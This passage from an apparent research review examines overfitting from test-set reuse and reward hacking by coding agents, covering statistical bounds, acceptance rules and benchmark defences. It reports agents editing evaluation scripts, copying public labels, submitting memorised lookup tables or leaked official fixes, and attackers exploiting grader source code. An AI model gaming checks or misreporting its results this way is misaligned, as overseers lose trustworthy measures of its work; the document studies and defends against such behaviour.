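Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, state that with $k$ candidates and $n$ test examples, worst-case error grows as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ if the candidates are fixed in advance and as $\sqrt{k/n}$ if they are chosen adaptively. A loop can fall into the adaptive case unintentionally, for example by merging all the prompt edits that scored above average, because the merge combines guesses according to their reported scores.

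### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a score only when it is clearly a new best. They write it in terms of error rates; with pass rates, the steps are:

1. Choose a step size $\eta$, such as 2 points.
2. Score each submission on the hidden tests.
3. If it beats the best reported score by more than $\eta$, report the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
4. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

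The random-guess attack fails because few lucky fluctuations are large enough to cross the step, and the attacker learns nothing about the rest.

With a suitable step size $\eta$, the reported best score is, with high probability, within order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true best score among the submissions, however the entrant chose them. The proof counts the possible histories of a run. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so a short list of which submissions improved the score, and to what value, describes the whole run. Each possible list determines a fixed set of candidates, and the bound for fixed candidates then applies to all of them at once.

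The error now grows with the logarithm of $k$ instead of its square root, but the guarantee is weak for small test sets. For 500 tests and 100 submissions, the explicit form of the theorem allows an error of more than 40 points whatever the step size. The method did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt used 4,000 random labels to attack a version that sets its step size from how much the difference between submissions varies. Its reported score stayed within the error expected from random lists, while the ordinary leaderboard's score was strongly biased. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

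Later work found limits. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Parallel runs of a self-improving loop, each with its own record of the best score, would raise the same problem if they pooled their information.

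A stricter variant returns only one bit: whether the submission beat the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, limit the run to $T$ submissions and a fixed number of improvements. Up to the $j$-th improvement there are at most $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible histories, and the error is at most

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

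where $\delta_j$ is that improvement's share of the failure probability. This is the first formula with histories in place of candidates. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the margin runs from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 500 examples it would run from 7.5 to 15 points.

On all eight datasets in their experiments, Claude-based research agents that received only the one-bit answer did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores.

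### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different route. Their method, Thresholdout, uses the hidden set, or holdout, to check scores from a training set that the analyst can see in full:

1. Set a threshold $T$, such as 1 point, and a budget $B$ of overfitting warnings.
2. For each candidate, compute the average score on both sets.
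3. If the two differ by less than $T$ plus a little random noise, return the training score.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with fresh noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

If a candidate scores 92% on the training set and 91.8% on the holdout, the answer will usually be 92%, so the analyst learns only that the two scores agree. If the holdout score is 80%, the analyst gets roughly 80% and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise limits any single holdout item's influence on the answers. This property, called differential privacy, prevents the analyst from fitting the holdout.

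For $m$ adaptively chosen queries, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth with probability $1-\beta$, as long as the budget lasts and the holdout has at least

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

items. The number of queries can grow exponentially with $n$, provided that the budget grows more slowly than $n^2$. The constants are another matter. With those in the proof, 100 queries at an accuracy of 10 points and 95% confidence need more than a million holdout items, even with a budget of one. The theorem explains why the method works, but a team could not use it to size a test suite.

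In a coding loop, the visible tests could serve as the training set, but the visible and hidden tests would have to be random halves of one pool. SpecBench's hidden tests combine features that its visible tests check individually, so the gap between the two scores could exceed the threshold simply because the hidden tests are harder.

### Computational limits

In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm given a hidden sample of $n$ items can accurately answer much more than $n^3$ arbitrary adaptive queries. In their proof, an analyst recovers the sample almost item by item, using roughly $n^2$ queries for each, and then asks queries that cannot be answered accurately from the rest of the sample. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False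 Discovery* (2014) lowered the limit to about $n^2$, which nearly matches what efficient algorithms can achieve. If all the queries are fixed beforehand, simply averaging over the sample gives accurate answers to exponentially many.

The Ladder avoids this barrier by tracking only the best score, and Thresholdout does so by answering from the holdout only a limited number of times. For 500 tests, $n^2$ is 250,000, far more queries than the loops in the case reports made. Ordinary noise in small test sets is a problem for those loops long before computational hardness matters.

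### Less overfitting than the worst case

Reusing a test set has often caused less overfitting in practice than in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants could see the public score during the competition, but the private score stayed hidden until the end. The two agreed closely in most competitions, and overfitting among the top entries was typically less than 1 point of accuracy. The exceptions usually had tiny test sets or non-random splits. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later history of the platform, also identifies competitions with large differences between the two scores.

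Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They attribute the drops to slightly harder images rather than a decade of overfitting, because the models kept almost the same order and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting the old test, the later models should have gained less on the new one.

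Several features of image research may explain the result. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that competing models make very similar predictions, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer distinct queries. Feldman and colleagues found that a test set is also harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gained only about 3% from 5,000 queries. This partly protects hidden tests of code too, since a random program almost never prints the right output. The protection is lost where a specification allows two plausible behaviours and the score reveals which one a test requires.

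Bertran and colleagues suggest a third reason, which is that successful strategies are simple. An agent that saw only the training data and a 32-token summary of another agent's strategy came close to or beat the original result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Their agents did not overfit when they saw only scores. But when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was over 10% better than the separate holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

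A self-improving coding loop may resemble the second condition more than the first. It can keep generating proposals indefinitely, it often reads the details of failed tests, and its edits can store a workaround for a single task. Its test sets are also often small, because one coding task can take an agent many minutes, whereas Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples for most datasets. *RRSI* (2026), a study of loops that edit harnesses, found that earlier methods kept little of their gain on unseen tasks, and several ended up performing worse than the harness they started with.

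Shared benchmarks can reach the same state even if no single team searches hard. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Even if all those entries had been fixed in advance, the simple bound would allow an error of 25 points.

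### Acceptance rules in two recent loops

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes graders for agent tasks, and shows how a real project decided whether to keep or reject an edit. The researchers split the tasks into fit, validation and test sets before they began to improve the system's harness. The split was 43, 19 and 27 for a set of customer-service tasks, and 98, 42 and 60 for SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench. A loop of 32 rounds then proposed edits and measured how well the resulting graders agreed with the official ones.

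The rule for keeping an edit changed along the way:

| Rounds | Condition for acceptance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Any positive mean change on validation tasks, with no benchmark worse and regression checks passed; no significance test | 2 |
| 12–25 | Change larger than a benchmark's usual noise, plus a confirming run | 2, each for one benchmark |
| 26–32 | Significant result in a permutation test, plus a confirming run and a significant pooled result | 0 |

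The permutation test randomly swaps the old and new results for whole tasks 10,000 times and counts how often this produces a gain as large as the real one. The first rule was far easier to pass. If four benchmarks each moved up or down at random, a worthless edit would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing, and with eleven such edits there would be about an even chance that at least one was accepted.

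The evidence does not show that the two early edits were flukes, or that the strict rule would have stopped them. A model proposed the early edits and researchers designed most of the later ones, and the easy improvements may have come first. An automatic check also rejected edits that named a task or a benchmark, which blocks the crudest overfitting. The published scores on the customer-service tasks and SWE-bench come from the fit and validation tasks. The team added two other benchmarks after the design was settled. These give cleaner evidence for Veritas as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of the two accepted edits.

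Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, built a rule with a guarantee, called REUSE. The proposer learns only which candidate won, if any. At round $t$, after $p$ earlier acceptances and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets an error allowance of

$$\frac{\alpha}{K H}\cdot\frac{1}{t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)}, \qquad H = K^p\binom{t-1}{p}$$

where $\alpha$ is the error allowance for the whole run and $H$ is the number of histories that could have led to this round. The first fraction shares the allowance among those histories and the $K$ candidates, and the second shares it among rounds and numbers of acceptances. The demands rise quickly. At round ten, with eight candidates, two earlier acceptances and $\alpha = 0.05$, a new version must succeed on about 30 tasks that the current version fails, with none the other way round.

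In 200-round loops that tuned a classifier on a reused set of 2,000 examples, ordinary rules accepted changes that brought no real gain up to 20.7% of the time, while REUSE accepted none. But REUSE's final improvement of 7.02 points was no better than the 7.04 points from taking the best candidate each round, a method that overstated its result by only 0.43 points. Hu and Tang likewise found that stricter rules did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. A team can use a careful rule to decide which changes to believe, but neither study shows that doing so leads to a better system.

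### A design for a reusable test suite

These results support a three-way split, with less information leaving each successive set:

| Test set | What leaves it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Full tests, outputs and errors | As often as the agent likes |
| Selection | One bit: accept or reject | A number of queries fixed in advance |
| Final audit | One score, to people outside the loop | Once for each claim of improvement |

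The audit set can use the simple bound with $k = 1$, since nothing in the loop has depended on it. About 740 tests give a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence. Smaller audits are still worth running. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were off by about 6 points.

The limit on selection queries has to cover restarts, parallel runs and any human who adjusts the loop after looking at the results. Logs and failure messages also count towards the limit. The evaluation files that AIDE²'s outer agent can read could contain far more information than the one bit or rounded score that these bounds assume.

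Wahi follows part of this design. The orchestrating program extracts only the pass rate from the held-out cases, and no agent sees their contents. On a suite of 100 cases, performance improved by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases. On smaller suites the holdout had four to eight cases, so a single case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. Wahi skips the holdout for suites of under 20 cases.

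Once a team has used an audit result to change the loop, the audit set should be counted among the selection tests, and the next audit needs new tests. Fresh tests mainly improve the measurement rather than the system. Hu and Tang redrew the selection set every round in one setting, and this did not improve the final system.

The bounds in this section do not protect against tampering or a wrong oracle, because they all assume that the grader computes the score correctly and that the answer key is right.

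## Experiments that switch the defences on and off

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested controls against tampering and leakage by comparing agents on the same tasks with and without each control. They measured single attempts at a task, and none ran a self-improving loop over many generations, so they cannot show how a weakness grows once selection acts on it.

### Two defences, four regimes

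*RewardHackingAgents*, the benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, has the cleanest design. An agent tries to improve a machine-learning model that predicts credit risk, classifies small images or judges the sentiment of a sentence. Each attempt, or episode, runs as follows:

1. The benchmark copies the task into a fresh workspace, including the training script, the evaluation script and a reference program that computes the correct score.
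2. The agent proposes edits to any of these files, and the benchmark applies them.
3. Training and evaluation run. A log records each file that the code reads or writes, which script did so, and whether the file holds training, validation or test data, or leaked answers.
4. Detectors check whether the evaluation script has changed, whether training read any test data or leaked answers, and whether the reported score matches the reference score.

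A mismatch between the two scores does not count as gaming without other evidence. This rule prevented false alarms when a control agent that edited nothing produced mismatches in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. The detectors flagged none of them.

Atinafu and Cohen ran every kind of agent under four regimes. Locking the evaluator means a clean copy outside the workspace computes the score. Denying test data means the training code gets an error if it tries to open a restricted file. The table gives the share of episodes in which gaming succeeded. This share was the same for both language models.

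| Regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Ordinary agents, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacker succeeded in every episode when only one defence was on, using the route that defence did not block, and in 0 of 120 episodes per model when both were on.

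Much of this pattern follows from how the regimes work. When the evaluator is locked, the benchmark replaces the reported score with the trusted one, so an edit to the evaluation script cannot affect the result. The experiment confirms that each control blocks the attacks it was designed to block, but not those the other control targets. The published confidence interval puts the attack success rate under both defences below 3%, but it applies only to the prepared attacks on these three tasks.

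### What the 50% figure measures

The ordinary agents were instructed to improve the score, with no suggestion that they cheat. They tried to alter the evaluator in half of their episodes, but the log contained no attempts to read test data during training.

The 50% figure combines two types of agent, with 120 episodes each per model and regime. The rate would be exactly 50% if one type always tampered and the other never did. If each episode instead had an independent 50% chance of tampering, the chance of exactly 120 in 240 would be about 5% for one model and about 0.3% for both. The published rate of 0.5 may be rounded, though. Because Atinafu and Cohen do not report the two types separately, the figure is a poor estimate of how often a given agent would tamper.

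An "attempt" also includes any edit to the evaluation script, whatever its purpose, and some edits could have been clumsy repairs. But where agents could edit the evaluator, reported scores were often well above the reference scores, so at least some of the tampering inflated results.

The absence of leakage is weaker evidence, because the models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), are far less capable than current coding agents. The log also runs inside the process it monitors and can miss files opened by other programs that process starts. *Truthgate* (2026), a system for checking coding agents, instead keeps its records on the host machine, outside the agent's sandbox. These records include the operating system kernel's network counters and a signed log of every tool call.

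Locking the evaluator increased the ordinary agents' median running time by 25–31%, while denying access to test data added only a few percent. Both defences together added about 2% for the control agent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the ordinary agents running more evaluations, each of which requires more trusted checking. The same protection would slow a loop more if it graded its work often.

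### Larger models do look for answers

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 larger models a command line, a Python interpreter and longer tasks, such as building a data pipeline or tracing a fault through server logs. The models, which include OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than today's best but much stronger than the pair in RewardHackingAgents. Skipping or faking a required step was the most common kind of exploit, at 31%, while leakage made up 24%.

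*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports a case in which leakage completely replaced the intended work. An agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, found the hidden tests and the official fix in its container and submitted that fix.

Thaman tested four controls, first singly and then together:

| Controls switched on | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
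| Randomised file names or markers in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict parsing | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 points that could be removed, so more than one control must have been able to block some of the exploits. If each control had removed the same fraction of the exploits left by the others as it removed on its own, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit, which is close to the measured 0.8%. Thaman gives no confidence intervals for the single controls, so their ranking may be partly due to chance.

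The overlap makes these controls less distinct than the two in RewardHackingAgents, but the practical result is similar. Protecting the grader and restricting file access each left more than half of the exploits in place. Tampering and leakage are separate failures, so a team needs a control for each. Agents in Thaman's experiment completed 82.8% of tasks with all four controls on and 83.2% with none, so the controls did not noticeably hurt legitimate work.

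Some restrictions do lower performance on solvable tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents tests that contradict the written specification, so agents can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored those scores and stopped agents from changing the tests. The agents could still write code to fit particular tests, which blocking edits to the test files cannot prevent.

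### Letting one agent attack the grader and another repair it

A locked grader can still accept bad work if its checks are weak. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the search for such weaknesses with three agents:

1. **Attack.** The first agent tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and learns from the failed ones.
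2. **Repair.** If an attack succeeds, the second agent edits the grader or its environment to block it.
3. **Validate.** A third agent attempts the task honestly. If the repaired grader accepts the solution, the repair stays; otherwise the loop discards it and tells the repairing agent what went wrong.

The loop ends when all three attacks in a round fail or after ten rounds, not counting rounds that only import repairs from other tasks. A shared store lets repairs from one task protect others. The attacker can read the grader's source code for most of the run, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without it.

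Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to attack and repair the graders, then tested them with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the source code. In some tests it received a description of a publicly known exploit, and in others it had to find its own. They tested the method on KernelBench and on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

| Share accepted by the grader | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
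|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using a known exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without a hint | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures are for a grader that was corrected again after the loop ended. To save money, the team had validated repairs there with a fixed reference solution instead of an agent. That solution did not use a common method of loading custom kernels, so nobody noticed when repairs blocked the method. The loop's final grader rejected every honest kernel as well as every attack. The team then showed the repairing agent an honest kernel that the grader had rejected, and the agent relaxed two checks. Honest solutions passed again, and all the attacks still failed.

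The same relaxation had a different effect on an earlier version. After five rounds, the strict grader accepted 5% of the known exploits, while the relaxed one accepted 41%. The low rate at that stage depended largely on the overly strict checks. A low attack rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the same grader also accepts honest solutions.

On Terminal Bench, an agent did validate the repairs, but the graders still became more likely to reject honest solutions. One repaired grader compared a program's calculations with a reference, which stopped faked results but also caused it to reject legitimate solutions that used a slightly different formula.

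### Why KernelBench was easier to close

All the KernelBench tasks in this experiment use one grader, so a repair for one task works for the rest. The team evaluated the finished grader on the first task, matrix multiplication, and the repairs that survived there all came from work on 13 other tasks.

Terminal Bench has no such common standard. Its tasks call for different files, programs and system settings, and each has its own tests. Zhong and colleagues also found tasks that no test inside the container could grade. For example, if the task is to erase a file securely, the container looks the same whether the agent overwrote the data or only deleted the file.

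Variety is only part of the explanation, because the Terminal Bench tests also ran in the container where the agent had worked. All eight known exploits in that part of the study relied on altering this shared environment, so repairing the tests one by one was a poor way to stop them.

In a follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an overlapping team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separated the two factors. They moved grading to a fresh container and copied across only the files the agent was supposed to produce. They tested this isolation with and without 15 rounds of search and repair on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The attacker was Claude Opus 5, and another model judged whether each success was a real exploit.

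| Defence | Known exploits | No hints | Attacker can read the grader's source | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolation only | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Search and repair only | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Both | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Isolation provided most of the protection against known exploits, as expected when those exploits target a shared environment. Against an attacker without hints, the two defences were about equally effective and worked better together. When the attacker could read the source, neither defence had much effect alone, but together they cut the attacker's success rate by 36 percentage points.

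A varied benchmark can therefore become highly resistant to familiar attacks. In the earlier experiment, 39% of the known exploits still worked on Terminal Bench, but with the combined defence only 1% to 5% did, depending on the attacking model. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this comparison can't show that isolation caused the full improvement. Within the follow-up, however, removing isolation raised the success rate of known exploits from 5.2% to 82.0%.

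The repaired graders also remained usable. Zeng and colleagues required each repair to accept earlier honest solutions and a fresh attempt by an agent, and to pass a review that checked for changes to the task. The final success rate for honest attempts was 91.2% with these checks and 71.2% without them. The full process cost an estimated $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in recorded model fees, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it.

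*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that a benchmark's initial design matters. Their auditing tool, BenchJack, found exploits in ten agent benchmarks, and a coding agent then patched them. The original exploits almost stopped working, but a fresh search found new ones in many of the benchmarks. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks, which already had better isolation and more structured grading. Three rounds of repair brought that share below 10% in all four, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero despite containing hundreds of web and desktop tasks.

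### Known exploits and new ones

Zhong and colleagues report that none of the 133 attacks based on known exploits succeeded on KernelBench from the eighth round onwards, but their own attacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. The 0% result therefore does not mean that the grader had no exploits left. The known exploits were a fair test in one respect, because they came from other teams' public reports and the repairing agent never saw them, but they covered only part of what an attacker could do.

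The attacks also could not adapt, because Zhong and colleagues generated the kernels once and scored the same files against each version of the grader. This is reasonable for an attacker that gets no feedback, but an agent in a self-improving loop sees a score after each attempt and can change its approach. Even the tests that used stronger models without hints did not let the attacker learn from the repaired grader's responses.

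The follow-up tested a harder case in which the attacker could see the current grader's source. After isolation and repair, three attacking models still succeeded in 44–81% of attempts on KernelBench with the source, compared with at most 2% without it. On Terminal Bench, they succeeded in 40–63% of attempts with the source. KernelBench's narrow grader had stopped familiar attacks, but it was no closer to being secure against an attacker who could read its source.

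Search and repair can make known attacks more likely to succeed when the search misses the kind of exploit they use. In one version of the Terminal Bench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the attacker could not read the grader and did not find the sort of exploit described in the public reports. After the repairs, known exploits succeeded 50.7% of the time, up from 42.9%, possibly because the added code gave them more to interfere with.

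A self-improving loop probably falls between the two test conditions. Its agents may never see the grader's source, but they can learn about the grader from repeated scores. Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing to search for flaws as agents become more capable, but have not yet tried this during training. In their tests, the first two rounds of repair cut the success rate of an attacker with the source by 19 points, and the last five cut it by only 4.

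## What hidden tests catch and miss in coding agents

Researchers used withheld tests to expose overfitted code well before language models could write it. Automated program repair searches for a change to a faulty program that makes its tests pass. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tried two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 998 faulty programs by students on an introductory course. The instructor had written one set of tests from the assignments, and the researchers generated a second set from model solutions. In the main experiment, the tools searched for patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers ran each patch that passed them all on the second set. The median patch passed only 75% of the second set. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was about as likely to break something as to fix it. The students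 overfitted their own repairs too. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is unavoidable wherever a test suite stands in for a full specification.

### Testing features in combination

SpecBench applies the same idea to language-model agents that build whole programs. The reward hacking gap, which Zhao and colleagues calculate for each program, is

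$$\Delta = v - h$$

where $v$ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and $h$ is the share of hidden tests.

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. A hidden test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by department, and keep only the groups that meet some condition. One submission implemented each feature separately, and its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. It passed all the visible tests, which check one feature at a time, but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points.

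The reference solutions for the 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit is loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.21, so size doesn't reliably predict the gap on any particular task.

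Zhao and colleagues also compared three ways of organising the search. AIDE branches out from the best candidate so far. Linear and Autoresearch both refine a single program, but Linear returns the last version, while Autoresearch keeps the version with the highest visible score. None was consistently better. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode with AIDE. The largest gaps often grew as the search went on.

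In one run on the C compiler task, for example, Codex, working under AIDE, wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced the lookup table of memorised answers described earlier, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the lookup table because it ranked candidates by visible score. Ranking by hidden score would have kept the real compiler, but each such use would make the hidden tests slightly less reliable as an independent check.

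An earlier version of the study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured the same problem on optimisation tasks. For 43 tasks from KernelBench, the visible score was a kernel's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the training speed of a complete model that used it. For ten contest problems from ALE-Bench, the visible score covered a few test cases and the hidden score covered the full set. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. On KernelBench, visible success exceeded real success by 26.4 points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100.

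Not all of this is gaming. If a kernel takes up 1% of a model's training time, doubling its speed saves only half a percent of that time, which ordinary timing variation can hide. If the measured training speed didn't rise, the study would count that kernel as reward hacking.

### Gaming and inability

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between visible and hidden test scores as a sign of reward hacking, because the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification. But an agent can understand a requirement, try to meet it, and fail. Making features work together is harder than making each work alone, so an honest agent with limited ability would also do worse on the hidden tests.

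The results across models fit this reading. Weaker models had larger gaps. Every model scored near 100% on the visible tests, so $\Delta$ was roughly $1 - h$, and ranking models by their gap was almost the same as ranking them by how many hidden tests they failed. Zhao and colleagues also read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that did not work together or from missed edge cases, and they say the database program was not a deliberate hack.

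They tested the explanation more directly by adding combined-feature tests to the visible set. Agents that could combine features but had no incentive to do so should then have improved. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly moved. Lack of feedback therefore explains some of the gaps, but in other cases the agents probably lacked the ability.

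Visible and hidden test scores can also differ because the two sets of tests cover different things. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had never used SpecBench, yet the compiler still scored higher on the benchmark's visible tests (97.8%) than on its hidden ones (83.3%). Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The test suite used during development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking in human-guided work, but it looks more like ordinary missing test coverage.

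A gap of zero does not guarantee quality either. Some agents on the compiler task had no gap because their compilers did not work at all, so the hidden pass rate is more useful than the gap for deciding whether to accept a program. The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure, since a locked grader does not help an agent that cannot get its features to work together.

### Hidden tests drawn from the visible pool

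In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) came to a much less favourable view of hidden tests. They tested three 2025 coding agents on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the visible test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit all four. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, as hidden tests.

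They looked for gaming in three ways: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and language models that judged the final code. People then reviewed the flagged cases. The table pools the three agents' results on the 145 problems with sound tests. Its counts are derived from the published percentages. A "heuristic" is a partial method that works on many of the tests, such as solving small inputs properly and always printing 0 for large ones.

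| Reviewers' verdict | Passed all tests | Passed visible, failed hidden | Failed visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Gaming | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the test script after passing | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden tests were an imperfect detector of gaming. The middle column contains only two of the five gaming cases, and it also contains four honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Two other gaming attempts failed even the visible tests, because the agent had stored answers for only some of them. In the remaining case, Gemini had changed the test script and removed its time limit, but its solution was correct, so no hidden test could have exposed the edit.

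GPT-5 did better as a judge, wrongly flagging one honest solution on these problems and missing no known case of gaming. But the evidence is thin, because the comparison of judges rests on 12 positive cases, including some from problems with faulty tests. People reviewed the flagged submissions but only a sample of the others, so gaming that every method missed would probably count as honest work.

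SpecBench and EvilGenie disagree less than they seem to, partly because their hidden tests differ. SpecBench's hidden tests check behaviour that its visible tests do not. EvilGenie's are a random sample from the same source as the visible ones, so a heuristic that exploits a pattern in the visible cases will often pass them too, and three heuristics passed every test. EvilGenie also counts as reward hacking some actions in the workspace, such as editing a script, that may leave the program unchanged. Comparing the test files before and after the run catches those edits directly.

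The studies also measure different things. Hidden tests check whether a program works, while Gabor and colleagues tried to determine whether the agent had cheated. A judge can spot a list of stored answers in a short contest solution. Faults in SpecBench's database would be harder to spot, because each piece of code looks reasonable and the problem lies in how the pieces fit together. Zhao and colleagues cite a separate collection of 517 recorded runs, covering 54 kinds of exploit, on which GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of only 63%.

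### Pressure to raise a public score

In EvilGenie, agents worked on a problem for ten minutes without user intervention. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user keeps asking for a higher score, as a self-improving loop in effect does. Its benchmark has 34 machine-learning tasks based on Kaggle competitions. Each workspace contains training data and a public evaluation set with labels (the correct answers), while a private set stays hidden. After every round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands an improvement, for up to 30 rounds.

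Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each task. In 403 of the 1,326 runs, the agent raised or tried to raise its public score by misusing the public labels. The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates for each model family fit the lower figure. The behaviour occurred on every task. GPT models mostly copied the labels into their predictions, while Claude models more often trained on them. A language model identified the cases. On a sample that people also labelled, it missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged two, so the true number is probably higher.

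More capable agents exploited the labels more often. The rank correlation between an agent's private performance and its exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. By contrast, SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden scores shrinks as models improve. Both results make sense if the gap mostly reflects ability, while the label study measures whether agents choose to exploit the labels. A team that tracked only the gap could conclude that a stronger model games the tests less, when the model may just write programs that pass more of them.

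The private score also reveals cheating more clearly on some tasks than on others. When locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the public labels and scored 1.00 in public and 0.00 in private. When normalising Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the labels and scored 1.00 in public, but its private score was only three points lower, at 0.97. Another run of the same model followed an explicit ban on using the labels and scored 0.97 on both, so the private score alone did not distinguish the two runs.

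Chen and colleagues then varied the user's tone and the instructions, testing four agents on three tasks for a total of 12 runs per condition. By round five, agents had exploited the labels in 25% of runs with polite requests, 75% when the user demanded a clear jump in the score, and 42% when the user swore at the agent.

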